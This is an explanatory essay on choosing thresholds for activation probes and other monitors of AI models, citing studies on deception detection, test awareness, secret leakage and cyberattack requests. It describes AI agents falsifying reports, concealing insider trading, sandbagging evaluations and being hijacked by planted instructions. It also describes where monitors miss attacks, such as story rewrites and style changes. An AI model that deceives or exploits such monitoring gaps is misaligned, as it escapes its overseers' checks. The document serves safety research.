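When an alarm blocks a user, a false alarm stops somebody's legitimate work, and if there is no appeal, nobody may notice the mistake. Kramár and colleagues are unusual in publishing the weights they used to set a real probe's threshold: 5 for the miss rate, 2 for the false-alarm rate on hard negatives, and 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

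These weights apply to rates, and harmless cases are far more common than harmful ones, so a higher weight on false alarms does not mean that one false alarm matters more than one miss. With one test set of each kind, the weights would make one miss about as bad as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, but only about as bad as 10 if it is 1 in 100. The low weight on hard negatives makes sense if they are about 25 times rarer than ordinary requests, or if wrongly refusing one does less harm.

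**Sending a case to review.** A false alarm costs some of a reviewer's time and some of a user's privacy, so the threshold can be much lower than for blocking. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on computer-security alerts, states the optimal rule as a probability. An analyst should see an alert if its chance of being real is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

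With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is a probability of about 1%. The formula requires accurate probabilities for real traffic. The benefit of a review also depends on the reviewer. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the unsafe cases they read, reviewing a case prevents only 80% of its expected harm.

False alarms can also make later alarms less effective. Swets and colleagues describe cockpit warnings that were false so often that officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was true. The US aviation authority once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Buyers of such systems commonly specified a high hit rate but set no limit on false alarms.

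When an alarm stops an agent, a false alarm can be worse than a miss, though people tend to assume the opposite. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. An alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. Each restart carried a penalty of 1, compared with 0.1 for a typical successful run.

One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm stopped making progress. It caught 88% of one robot model's failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out. By the paper's figures, each correct alarm saved time equivalent to about 0.09 restarts, while each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24, because the robot had to restart a task it would have finished. A false alarm was about 14 times as bad as a miss. With 14% of runs failing, the monitor needed a false-alarm rate below 1.01% to be worth using,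 but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step would need a rate below a limit of 2.8% to 3.3%.

Monitors that read the robot model's activations ranked failures well but did worse. One with a target false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 26.5%. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms. A gentler response to the same alarms, in which the arm backed away and tried again, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but it did not make any monitor clearly worth using on the stronger robot models.

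All the failures in these experiments were timeouts, so a miss wasted a little time and broke nothing. A miss would do far more harm if an agent were about to delete a company's database. The same calculation applies in both cases, but it also matters whether the alarm leads to anything useful. Goel and colleagues' probe detected planted errors almost perfectly but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. When the model was asked to check its work after an alarm, it spoiled correct answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

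**Discounting a test result.** If a probe suggests that a model was aware of being tested, evaluators may decide not to count its good behaviour. A false alarm makes them discard a valid result, and a miss lets them trust behaviour that may have been put on for the test. The base rate may be high here, as Apollo Research saw such awareness in 14% of GPT-5's alignment-test samples. If the base rate is 14% and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the example probe is 1.34, with 95% hits and 9% false alarms. For behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if a miss is still 10 times as bad, the best threshold is 3.80, with 21% hits and 0.007% false alarms.

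How much evaluators lose by discarding a result depends on how much it could have shown. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. If evaluators want to know whether its rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, this result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they want to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds of the higher rate fall by only 23%, so discarding the result by mistake loses little. But if a model misbehaves even though it recognizes the test, that recognition is no reason to discount the result.

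### Several thresholds for graded responses

Operators can set more than one threshold, which gives them options between doing nothing and the most drastic response. Swets and colleagues suggest two or three when the possible actions differ in severity. Their example is law schools, which admit most applicants above one score, reject most below another, and read the applications in between more closely.

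Each threshold follows from the optimal rule, applied to two neighbouring responses. The question is how much extra the stronger response costs if the case is harmless, and how much it saves if the case is unsafe. Here is an invented set of costs, in units of one review, with the results for the example probe at a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if unsafe | Harmless conversations per million | Unsafe conversations per million |
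|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 1,000 | 990,310 | 25 |
| Review | 1 | 200 | 9,570 | 61 |
| Block | 50 | 0 | 20 | 14 |

Compared with ignoring a conversation, reviewing it adds a loss of 1 if it is harmless and avoids a loss of 800 if it is unsafe. Review is therefore worthwhile when the odds that the conversation is unsafe are above 1 to 800. Compared with review, blocking adds a loss of 49 if the conversation is harmless and avoids a loss of 200 if it is unsafe, so blocking is worthwhile when the odds are above 49 to 200, a probability of about 20%. The corresponding thresholds on the probe's score are 2.34 for review and 4.10 for blocking.

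The higher threshold is harder to set well, because few test cases score that high and because such scores may be weak evidence that a conversation is unsafe if unsafe scores vary less than safe ones. A cautious operator might use the probe's scores to choose which conversations to review, but never block anyone on a score alone.

*Removable Defects* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI system's choice between acting and asking for help. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that operators must be able to change it as the stakes rise. It also warns that a system's confidence in its own answer may be the wrong score to apply the threshold to, so the detector should be separate from the system that acts.

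### High-stakes thresholds that nobody reconsidered

John Swets spent much of his later career trying to persuade other fields to choose their thresholds deliberately. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), he complained that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two main examples were HIV tests and inspections of aircraft for dangerous flaws.

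Manufacturers set the thresholds for HIV tests when the tests were for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the tests to diagnose people without changing the thresholds. No one adjusted them for different populations either, although estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. According to Swets and colleagues, if errors had the same consequences in every population, the required likelihood ratio would range from about 3,000 to nearly 1. The actual thresholds of three widely used tests corresponded to likelihood ratios of 0.40, 1.15 and 1.20.

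A missed crack in an aircraft wing can kill hundreds of people, which is a reason to set the alarm threshold low, but cracks are very rare, which is a reason to set it high. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 250 technicians inspect them with ultrasound or electrical currents. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to almost 100%. Evidently they had no common threshold, and Swets and colleagues found no sign that anyone had responded to the problem.

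AI models can have badly placed thresholds too. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested a model that grades earthquake damage from photographs. The model identified only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms on 28 others, with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 1.35. Adding a direction associated with fear to the model's activations raised hits to 28 and, judging from the reported d' and c, false alarms to about 10. That may be a good trade after an earthquake, but d' fell by about 0.5, meaning the model became worse at telling unsafe buildings from the others.

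How a monitor's performance is presented may affect how well people set its threshold. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, no group of participants chose the best threshold for a fault detector. The group that came closest knew how likely a fault was with and without an alarm. Others knew the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which papers on probes normally report.

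### Can anyone put a price on a catastrophe?

One objection is that some harms can't be quantified. Nobody knows how much harm would result if an AI system helped to cause a pandemic or escaped human control, and many people would consider it wrong to express such an outcome as a number of inconvenienced users. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help, because the optimal rule would then flag every conversation, which makes the monitor useless.

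Swets and colleagues reply that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". In their example, a radiologist orders further tests when the chance of breast cancer is above 5%. Under the optimal rule, this means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises the figure to 49. They acknowledge that officials who state such a number invite criticism, but argue that criticism can improve decisions, whereas nobody can dispute an appeal to intuition.

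The same calculation works for a monitor. If the example probe has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio at its threshold is about 12. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold is optimal if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is far worse than that, the threshold should be lower.

This reply shows that a threshold implies a weighting of misses against false alarms even when operators refuse to state one, but it doesn't make the right weighting any easier to find. The implied weighting also depends on the base rate, as Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in the wider debate over how far values should influence standards of evidence in science. If the true base rate is 1 in a million, the same threshold implies that a miss is as bad as about 84,000 false alarms. The base rate of scheming is almost entirely unknown, so operators can't tell what weighting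 they have chosen.

The disagreement matters less with a better probe. With a d' of 3, raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 moves the hit rate at the best threshold from 49% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 0.12% to 6.7%. With a d' of 5, the same change moves the hit rate from 94% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 0.03% to 0.6%, so people who disagree widely about how bad a miss is could accept much the same monitor.

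## What counts as one decision?

A probe scores every token, but a reviewer reads a whole conversation and an operator stops a whole task. The alarm unit is the stretch of activity that one alarm decision covers. A false-alarm rate means little unless the alarm unit is stated. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of turns could wrongly flag 18% of harmless 20-turn tasks.

The number of false alarms in a factory also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) points out that an industrial detector that decides every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. A detector with the same rate that decided once an hour would raise a false alarm about every six weeks.

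### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless readings, and an alarm on any reading flags the whole conversation. A harmless conversation escapes only if all its readings stay below the threshold. If the *n* readings are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

false-alarm rate per conversation = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, the false-alarm rate is 23% over five readings, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep the rate per conversation at 1% over 1,000 tokens, the monitor can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless tokens. If scores on harmless tokens follow a bell curve, the threshold must be 4.26 standard deviations above their mean.

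Readings from the same conversation are rarely independent, because they share a topic and a writer. Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. If each of *n* readings has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the rate per conversation is at least *p* and at most *n* × *p* (or 100%, if that is smaller). It equals *p* if the same conversations trigger false alarms at every reading, and *n* × *p* if no conversation triggers more than one. For ten readings at 5% each, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and the only way to find it is to count how many conversations trigger at least one false alarm.

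Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, did this for AI agents under pressure from another agent. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent kept asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a linear probe on that agent's activations predicted whether the output would leak the secret. The probe's threshold was meant to flag 5% of outputs in episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

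On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the outputs in episodes where the agent never gave in. But the probe scored a median of 23 outputs in each of these episodes. If each output had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, about 69% of episodes that long would have at least one. The observed figure was 59%, so stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt most agents that were behaving well. With a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one in twenty of these episodes had an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks.

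With a fixed threshold, longer conversations are also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each harmless turn has an independent 0.5% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless two-turn conversation has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 50-turn conversation has a 22% chance. A test set of short conversations would therefore underestimate the false alarm rate per conversation for the heaviest users.

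### Averages and maxima

Flagging a conversation when any token's score exceeds the threshold is the same as comparing the maximum token score to the threshold. The alternative is to use the mean score. Which is better depends on whether the evidence is spread through the conversation or concentrated in one place.

The table shows each method's hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation. Each conversation has 100 tokens, and the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method in the last column splits the conversation into ten blocks of ten tokens, averages the scores within each block and takes the highest average.

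| Signal in the unsafe conversation | Mean | Maximum | Highest block average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token raised by 0.5 | 99.6% | 6% | 49% |
| All ten tokens of one block raised by 2 | 37% | 36% | 99.9% |
| One token raised by 5 | 3% | 90% | 7% |

The mean is excellent for a diffuse signal but nearly useless for a brief one, and the reverse is true of the maximum. Block averages are best when the signal lasts about as long as a block. In practice, probes usually average over overlapping windows, so the signal doesn't have to line up with a block. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* calls this the maximum of rolling means.

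Kramár and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts full of computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. Two probes that used maxima missed none, but they wrongly flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers had set the thresholds on short prompts, so these error rates were probably high partly because long prompts gave false alarms far more chances to occur. The probe they selected computed a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and took the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

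Using maxima doesn't always work this badly. A probe with the same architecture as the selected one, but which used maxima instead of window averages when it ran, missed 1.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts. An ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also worked when trained directly on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

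The alarm unit matters during training too. The data for *Constitutional Classifiers++* had one label per exchange, although the probe had to give a score at every token. If two exchanges shared the same harmless opening and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% throughout the opening, because half of the opening's labels would be "harmful". *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead gave most of the weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so training barely penalized a low score on the opening. It also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that a single unusually high score could not get a whole exchange flagged.

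Pooling can also fail because the probe's direction doesn't suit every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions on the last token of each text. Scoring new texts by the maximum over all tokens, instead of by the last token alone, lowered the AUC for truthfulness by up to 0.10. This doesn't prove that truthfulness is a diffuse signal, because the experiment did not include directions fitted on all the tokens.

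### How much repeated evidence adds

The mean did well on the diffuse signal because averaging cancels noise. Let each reading have a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0 in harmless cases and a mean of d' in unsafe ones. The average of *n* readings has the same two means, but if the readings are independent its variance is only 1/*n* and its standard deviation 1/√*n*. Dividing the distance between the means by this smaller standard deviation gives

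d' of the average = d' × √*n*

In the table, each token had a d' of only 0.5, and averaging 100 of them gave a d' of 5.

Correlation reduces this gain. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, so

d' of the average = d' × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

As *n* grows, the square root approaches but never exceeds 1/√ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits the gain to a factor of 3.2, however long the conversation is. In the example with 100 tokens, that correlation lowers d' from 5 to 1.5 and the hit rate from 99.6% to 21%.

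In these formulas, ρ is the correlation among cases of the same kind, all harmless or all unsafe. When the two kinds are pooled, a good monitor's scores also correlate because unsafe cases raise all of them, but that correlation is not a problem. The strict limit assumes that distant tokens correlate as much as neighbouring ones. If the correlation falls with distance, a longer conversation keeps adding evidence, though more slowly than √*n*.

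Shared noise does less harm when the task is to find the worst passage in a conversation. An unusual topic might raise every token's score by the same amount, which could make a harmless conversation look unsafe but would leave the ranking of its passages unchanged. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* analyzes the same effect in people looking for a target among several locations. Shared noise cancels when they choose the location with the strongest response, and the effective d' for the search is larger than for detection at a single location by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation in noise between locations. A correlation of 0.75 doubles d'. A probe could therefore be fairly poor at deciding which conversations to flag and still be good at showing a reviewer which passages to read.

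### Combining two monitors

Two monitors that score the same conversation are like two readings. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the d' of the best possible weighted combination of *m* observers, which need not be equally good:

d' of the team = √[ *m* × (variance of the members' d') / (1 − ρ) + *m* × (their mean d')² / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) ]

If two monitors each have a d' of 2, the combination has a d' of 2.83 when their errors are independent, 2.31 when the correlation is 0.5, and 2.05 when it is 0.9.

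Adding a weaker monitor may not improve detection. If one monitor has a d' of 2, the other has a d' of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the formula gives a combined d' of 2, the same as the better monitor alone. A plain average of their scores would be worse, with a d' of 1.73.

Sorkin tested the theory on teams of people, and some came close to the ideal. But in an experiment, people who weighed estimates from simulated advisers put too much trust in groups whose members were individually better and agreed with one another, even when the group as a whole was no more informative. An operator with five similar probes could easily make the same mistake by counting five alarms as five independent pieces of evidence.

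When two monitors answer only yes or no, the simplest ways to combine them are to raise an alarm when both flag a case (AND) or when either does (OR). Suppose each catches 90% of unsafe cases with 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent. AND then catches 81% with 0.25% false alarms, and OR catches 99% with 9.75%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AND improves on one monitor with a stricter threshold, which would catch only 55% at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Averaging the two monitors' scores is better still, catching 91% at that same rate, because a yes or no discards how strong the evidence was.

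*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends combining two monitors with AND when they raise false alarms on different cases, and with OR when they miss different cases. The advice is sound, but the paper's experiment supports it only weakly. A monitor based on activations raised some false alarms, while a hand-written sentence parser raised none. Combined with AND, they caught every true case without a false alarm, which the paper calls strictly better than either monitor alone. But AND only catches cases that both monitors catch, so the parser alone must also have caught every true case, and the combination did not improve on it.

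*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers better evidence. The paper took a weighted average of the scores from a probe and a separate language-model classifier, and tested the pair on about 7,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Fewer attacks succeeded against the pair than against either monitor alone, or against a pair of language-model classifiers that needed more compute. The probe's and classifier's rankings of the attempts were also less correlated than the two language-model classifiers' rankings. The weights were chosen on the same attempts used for testing, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

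Raghav found no such benefit from AND. When the probe could stop an agent only if a text monitor also flagged it, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, compared with 10 for the probe alone at a similar rate of interruptions. The text monitors missed most leaks at thresholds this strict, so requiring both flags lost some of the probe's hits.

### Setting a threshold for whole conversations

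An operator can avoid modelling the dependence between steps by calibrating the threshold on whole conversations. The operator takes the highest suspicion score from each harmless conversation in a labelled set, then chooses a threshold that only an acceptably small share of these maxima exceeds. The maxima already reflect how the chance of a false alarm compounds over many steps, as well as any correlation between the scores.

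*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* does this with a method called risk control, which can give either of two guarantees. The weaker one keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The stronger one keeps it within the limit for, say, 95% of those sets.

With 100 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the weaker guarantee allows four of them to exceed the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate is just under 5%, but there is a 44% chance that the true rate is above 5%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, at most one conversation can exceed the threshold, which is the rule Gao uses.

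The guarantees also require different minimum numbers of harmless conversations. With fewer than these, even a threshold at the highest harmless score isn't strict enough:

| Limit on false alarms | Minimum for a guarantee on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column uses Gao's formula for the smallest usable sample. The earlier example monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% for half its alarms to be true. By the same formula, certifying that rate would take about 31,500 harmless conversations.

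The examples used to measure a false-alarm rate must also be independent. A conversation with 1,000 tokens counts once, and so does a task that an agent attempts ten times. Three thousand turns from 100 conversations aren't enough to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation. An operator also can't reuse the conversations that trained the probe, because the probe has already learned to give them low scores. When Raghav used training episodes to set the strict threshold, which was intended to flag 5% of episodes in which the agent never gave in, it flagged 29% of such episodes in the test set.

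A more elaborate method updates the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far, taken together, after each new score. In harmless conversations this ratio averages 1 at every step. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an alarm that sounds when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1/20, or 5%, per conversation, however long the conversation lasts.

That guarantee holds only if the ratio is correct, and in practice the ratio has to be estimated from data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared the two approaches on solutions to mathematics problems, where an alarm was meant to signal a wrong answer. For Mistral-7B, the likelihood-ratio monitor exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. The single threshold stayed within its limits. It caught errors about as well as a version of the ratio method whose alarm level is set from calibration data instead of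 the theorem, and it flagged them earlier, on average about halfway through the solution.

Neither method can compensate for a poor score. When the score came from a separate model that checked each step, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. When it came from the probability Mistral assigned to its own words, which takes less compute, they caught about half. These experiments did not use probes, but the calibration works the same way for any score.

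### Four thresholds fixed before the test

Gao applied the stricter guarantee to monitors that used activations. In each of four settings, Gao set a threshold with 95% confidence on one set of harmless cases, then measured false alarms and hits on separate cases. Two settings involved single decisions about whether a request was high-stakes or whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. The other two involved agents, and the monitors predicted whether planted instructions would hijack the agent (on the AgentDojo benchmark) or whether a web agent would fail its task.

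| Setting and monitor | Harmless cases for the threshold | AUC | Hits and false alarms, 5% limit | Hits and false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, activations and text | 69 | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Refusals, activations and text | 372 | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| Hijacks, last token's activations | 100 | 0.803 | 5%, 0% | 53%, 18.7% |
| Hijacks, average activations | 100 | 0.922 per attempt | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% |
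| Web-agent failures, last token's activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required a hit rate of 80% at both limits, and no monitor reached it. Activations still helped in the first two settings. For high-stakes requests, a monitor that used only the text caught 38% at the 5% limit, and adding activations raised this to 64%. For refusals, the figure rose from 61% to 72%. Some of the refusal requests had also appeared in the training data, but the improvement was similar on the 762 that had not.

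The hijacking results depend heavily on what counts as one decision. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as a hit if any successful hijack did. A case with both kinds of attempt counted toward both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. The monitor with an AUC of 0.922 was good at ranking individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a hijack. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was far too strict for the test cases.

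The monitor that read the last token had the opposite problem, with its 10% threshold raising false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate at least that high would occur about once in 570 tries. More likely, the two sets of tasks differed. A 95% confidence level accounts for bad luck in drawing the calibration cases, but not for test cases of a different kind.

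Gao later recalculated the results for fewer attempts per case. At the 5% limit, a monitor that read only visible information caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases when each case was a single attempt, and 2 of 38 when each case consisted of ten attempts. With single attempts, the hit rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

That range shows how little data there was. The hijacking test fell short of Gao's own minimum of 40 positive cases and covered only one kind of attack. The study has a single author, and both agent settings used Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than the models companies deploy. Gao had also seen earlier results from the first two benchmarks before analysing them. The four settings were not a random sample of tasks, so they can't show how often probes fail as alarms, but they do show that a monitor with a high AUC and a properly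 calibrated threshold can still catch nothing.

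## How well do current probes perform?

Linear probes often have AUCs above 0.95 on data that resembles their training data, but do much worse on other data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, published hit rates for deception range from under 20% to almost 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in the harmless cases the studies used, because a probe that rarely flags ordinary chats may still flag many honest answers from a model under pressure to lie.

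### Deception, and the honest cases around it

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Their probe distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

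At the lower end, those figures seem inconsistent. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.96 catches only 56% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is probably because the AUC compares deceptive responses with honest ones on the same evaluation datasets, while the false-alarm rate comes from chats that have nothing to do with deception. A concealed insider trade is much easier to distinguish from a chat about recipes than from an honest report of the same trade.

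Running the same formula backwards suggests that, on a dataset with an AUC of 0.96, a threshold that catches 95% of deceptive responses would also flag about 20% of the honest ones, though unequal spreads could make the true figure higher or lower. The 1% rate is relevant to an operator whose traffic is mostly ordinary chat, but not to one who monitors agents that often have a reason to lie and usually don't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

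*AgentDecept* used harder cases. It gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and puts them under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. A run counts as falsification if the agent tells the user something that the record of its actions contradicts. The falsification probe was tested on 37 such runs and 295 others, all by Gemini models. A broader detector combined it with probes for concealment and equivocation, and raised an alarm if any of the three did. The AUCs were 0.979 and 0.943. Here are the hit rates that the equal-spread formula predicts from those AUCs, next to the observed ones:

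| False alarms per turn | Falsification, predicted | Falsification, observed | Any deception, predicted | Any deception, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 19% (7 of 37) | 46% | 18% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 79% | 57% (21 of 37) | 57% | 36% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 89% | 100% (37 of 37) | 72% | 74% (29 of 39) |

Chance alone doesn't explain the shortfall at 1%, because with 7 hits in 37 runs, the true hit rate is probably between 9% and 34%. Most of the falsified runs had top scores in a narrow band between the 5% and 1% thresholds, so a small change in the threshold can take the probe from catching nearly all of them to catching very few.

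The result is worse than it looks because hits are counted per run and false alarms per turn. Runs on the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 15% of honest runs of that length, and a 5% rate would do so in 56%. The threshold that catches every falsified run might therefore also interrupt most honest ones. Limiting false alarms to 1% of runs would require a stricter threshold, which would lower the hit rate further.

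At a 2% false-alarm rate, the broader detector caught fewer runs than the falsification probe alone, even though there were two more to catch. Its three probes probably shared one false-alarm allowance, and the two extra probes used up some of it while catching little.

The researchers also had to probe a different model from the one that was deceiving the user. Gemini's internals are not public, so they ran its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The result therefore shows how well deception can be detected from the activations of a model processing another model's transcript. A probe on the deceiving model's own activations could do better, since that model may represent information that never appears in the transcript.

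### Different lies need different probes

A probe's performance depends heavily on whether it was trained on the same kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the contrasting-instructions method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten deception datasets. Each training example pairs a statement of fact with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probe reads the activations on the statement but skips its last five tokens, so it has to learn the instruction's effect rather than whether the statement is true.

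With the standard pair of instructions, the AUC was highest, at 0.984, in a game that required the model to lie, and lowest, at 0.374, on questions where it was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. The AUC averaged 0.689 over all ten datasets. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore nearly always contained the information needed to tell lies from honest answers, but the standard probe often used the wrong direction to read it.

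In one of the failures, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions put the company's reputation above full disclosure. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model's departure from its assigned role. The same probe also flagged harmless fiction. A probe trained with instructions about telling outright lies correctly did not flag the Boeing answer.

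That probe was one of 16 that Natarajan and colleagues trained for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797. But they made this choice on the same data that produced the scores, so a probe could be chosen partly because it scored well by chance. When they used held-out examples to choose one probe for all the datasets, the average was only 0.721.

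Further tests suggest that some of the larger gain is real. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases out of 16. An operator who knows which kind of lie to worry about can therefore do better than with a general lie detector. But the chosen probe might still be a poor alarm, because with an AUC of 0.797 and equal spreads of scores for lies and honest responses, it would catch about 12% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

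Changing only the style of the text can break a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUC to 0.979–0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. The failure therefore came mostly from narrow training data, and larger models were not inherently harder to probe.

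Kumar also found that a single direction captured only part of the signal, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered it. This fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that different kinds of deception need different probes. However, five of their 16 kinds, including evasion and forgery, gave scores so similar to those for white lies that they may share one direction.

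### Cyberattacks and other high-stakes requests

For harmful requests, the most detailed published results come from Kramár and colleagues, who tested their Gemini probes on several kinds of harmless and harmful traffic. They give error rates at one fixed threshold instead of an AUC. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts and answered whether each was an attack:

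| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised by known methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
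| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On short attacks, the two monitors had the same hit rate, so their false alarms can be compared directly. The probe raised more than twice as many false alarms as the other monitor on ordinary coding requests, but fewer than half as many on harmless security questions, which are the hard negatives. The probe therefore raises fewer false alarms overall if more than about one in twenty harmless requests is a security question.

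In longer conversations, d' is similar for the two monitors, at 1.8 for the probe and 2.0 for Flash. The probe misses twice as many attacks but raises fewer false alarms, so most of the difference comes from its higher threshold, which an operator could lower. For attacks rewritten as stories, however, d' measured against ordinary coding requests is 2.6 for the probe and 3.6 for Flash. If scores for the attacks and the ordinary requests are equally spread, no threshold would let the probe match Flash.

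Kramár and colleagues estimate that running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. Sending Flash only the cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower weighted error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Every monitor they tested missed some attacks that were disguised by known methods or rewritten as stories, and they doubt that their techniques would help much against attackers who adapt.

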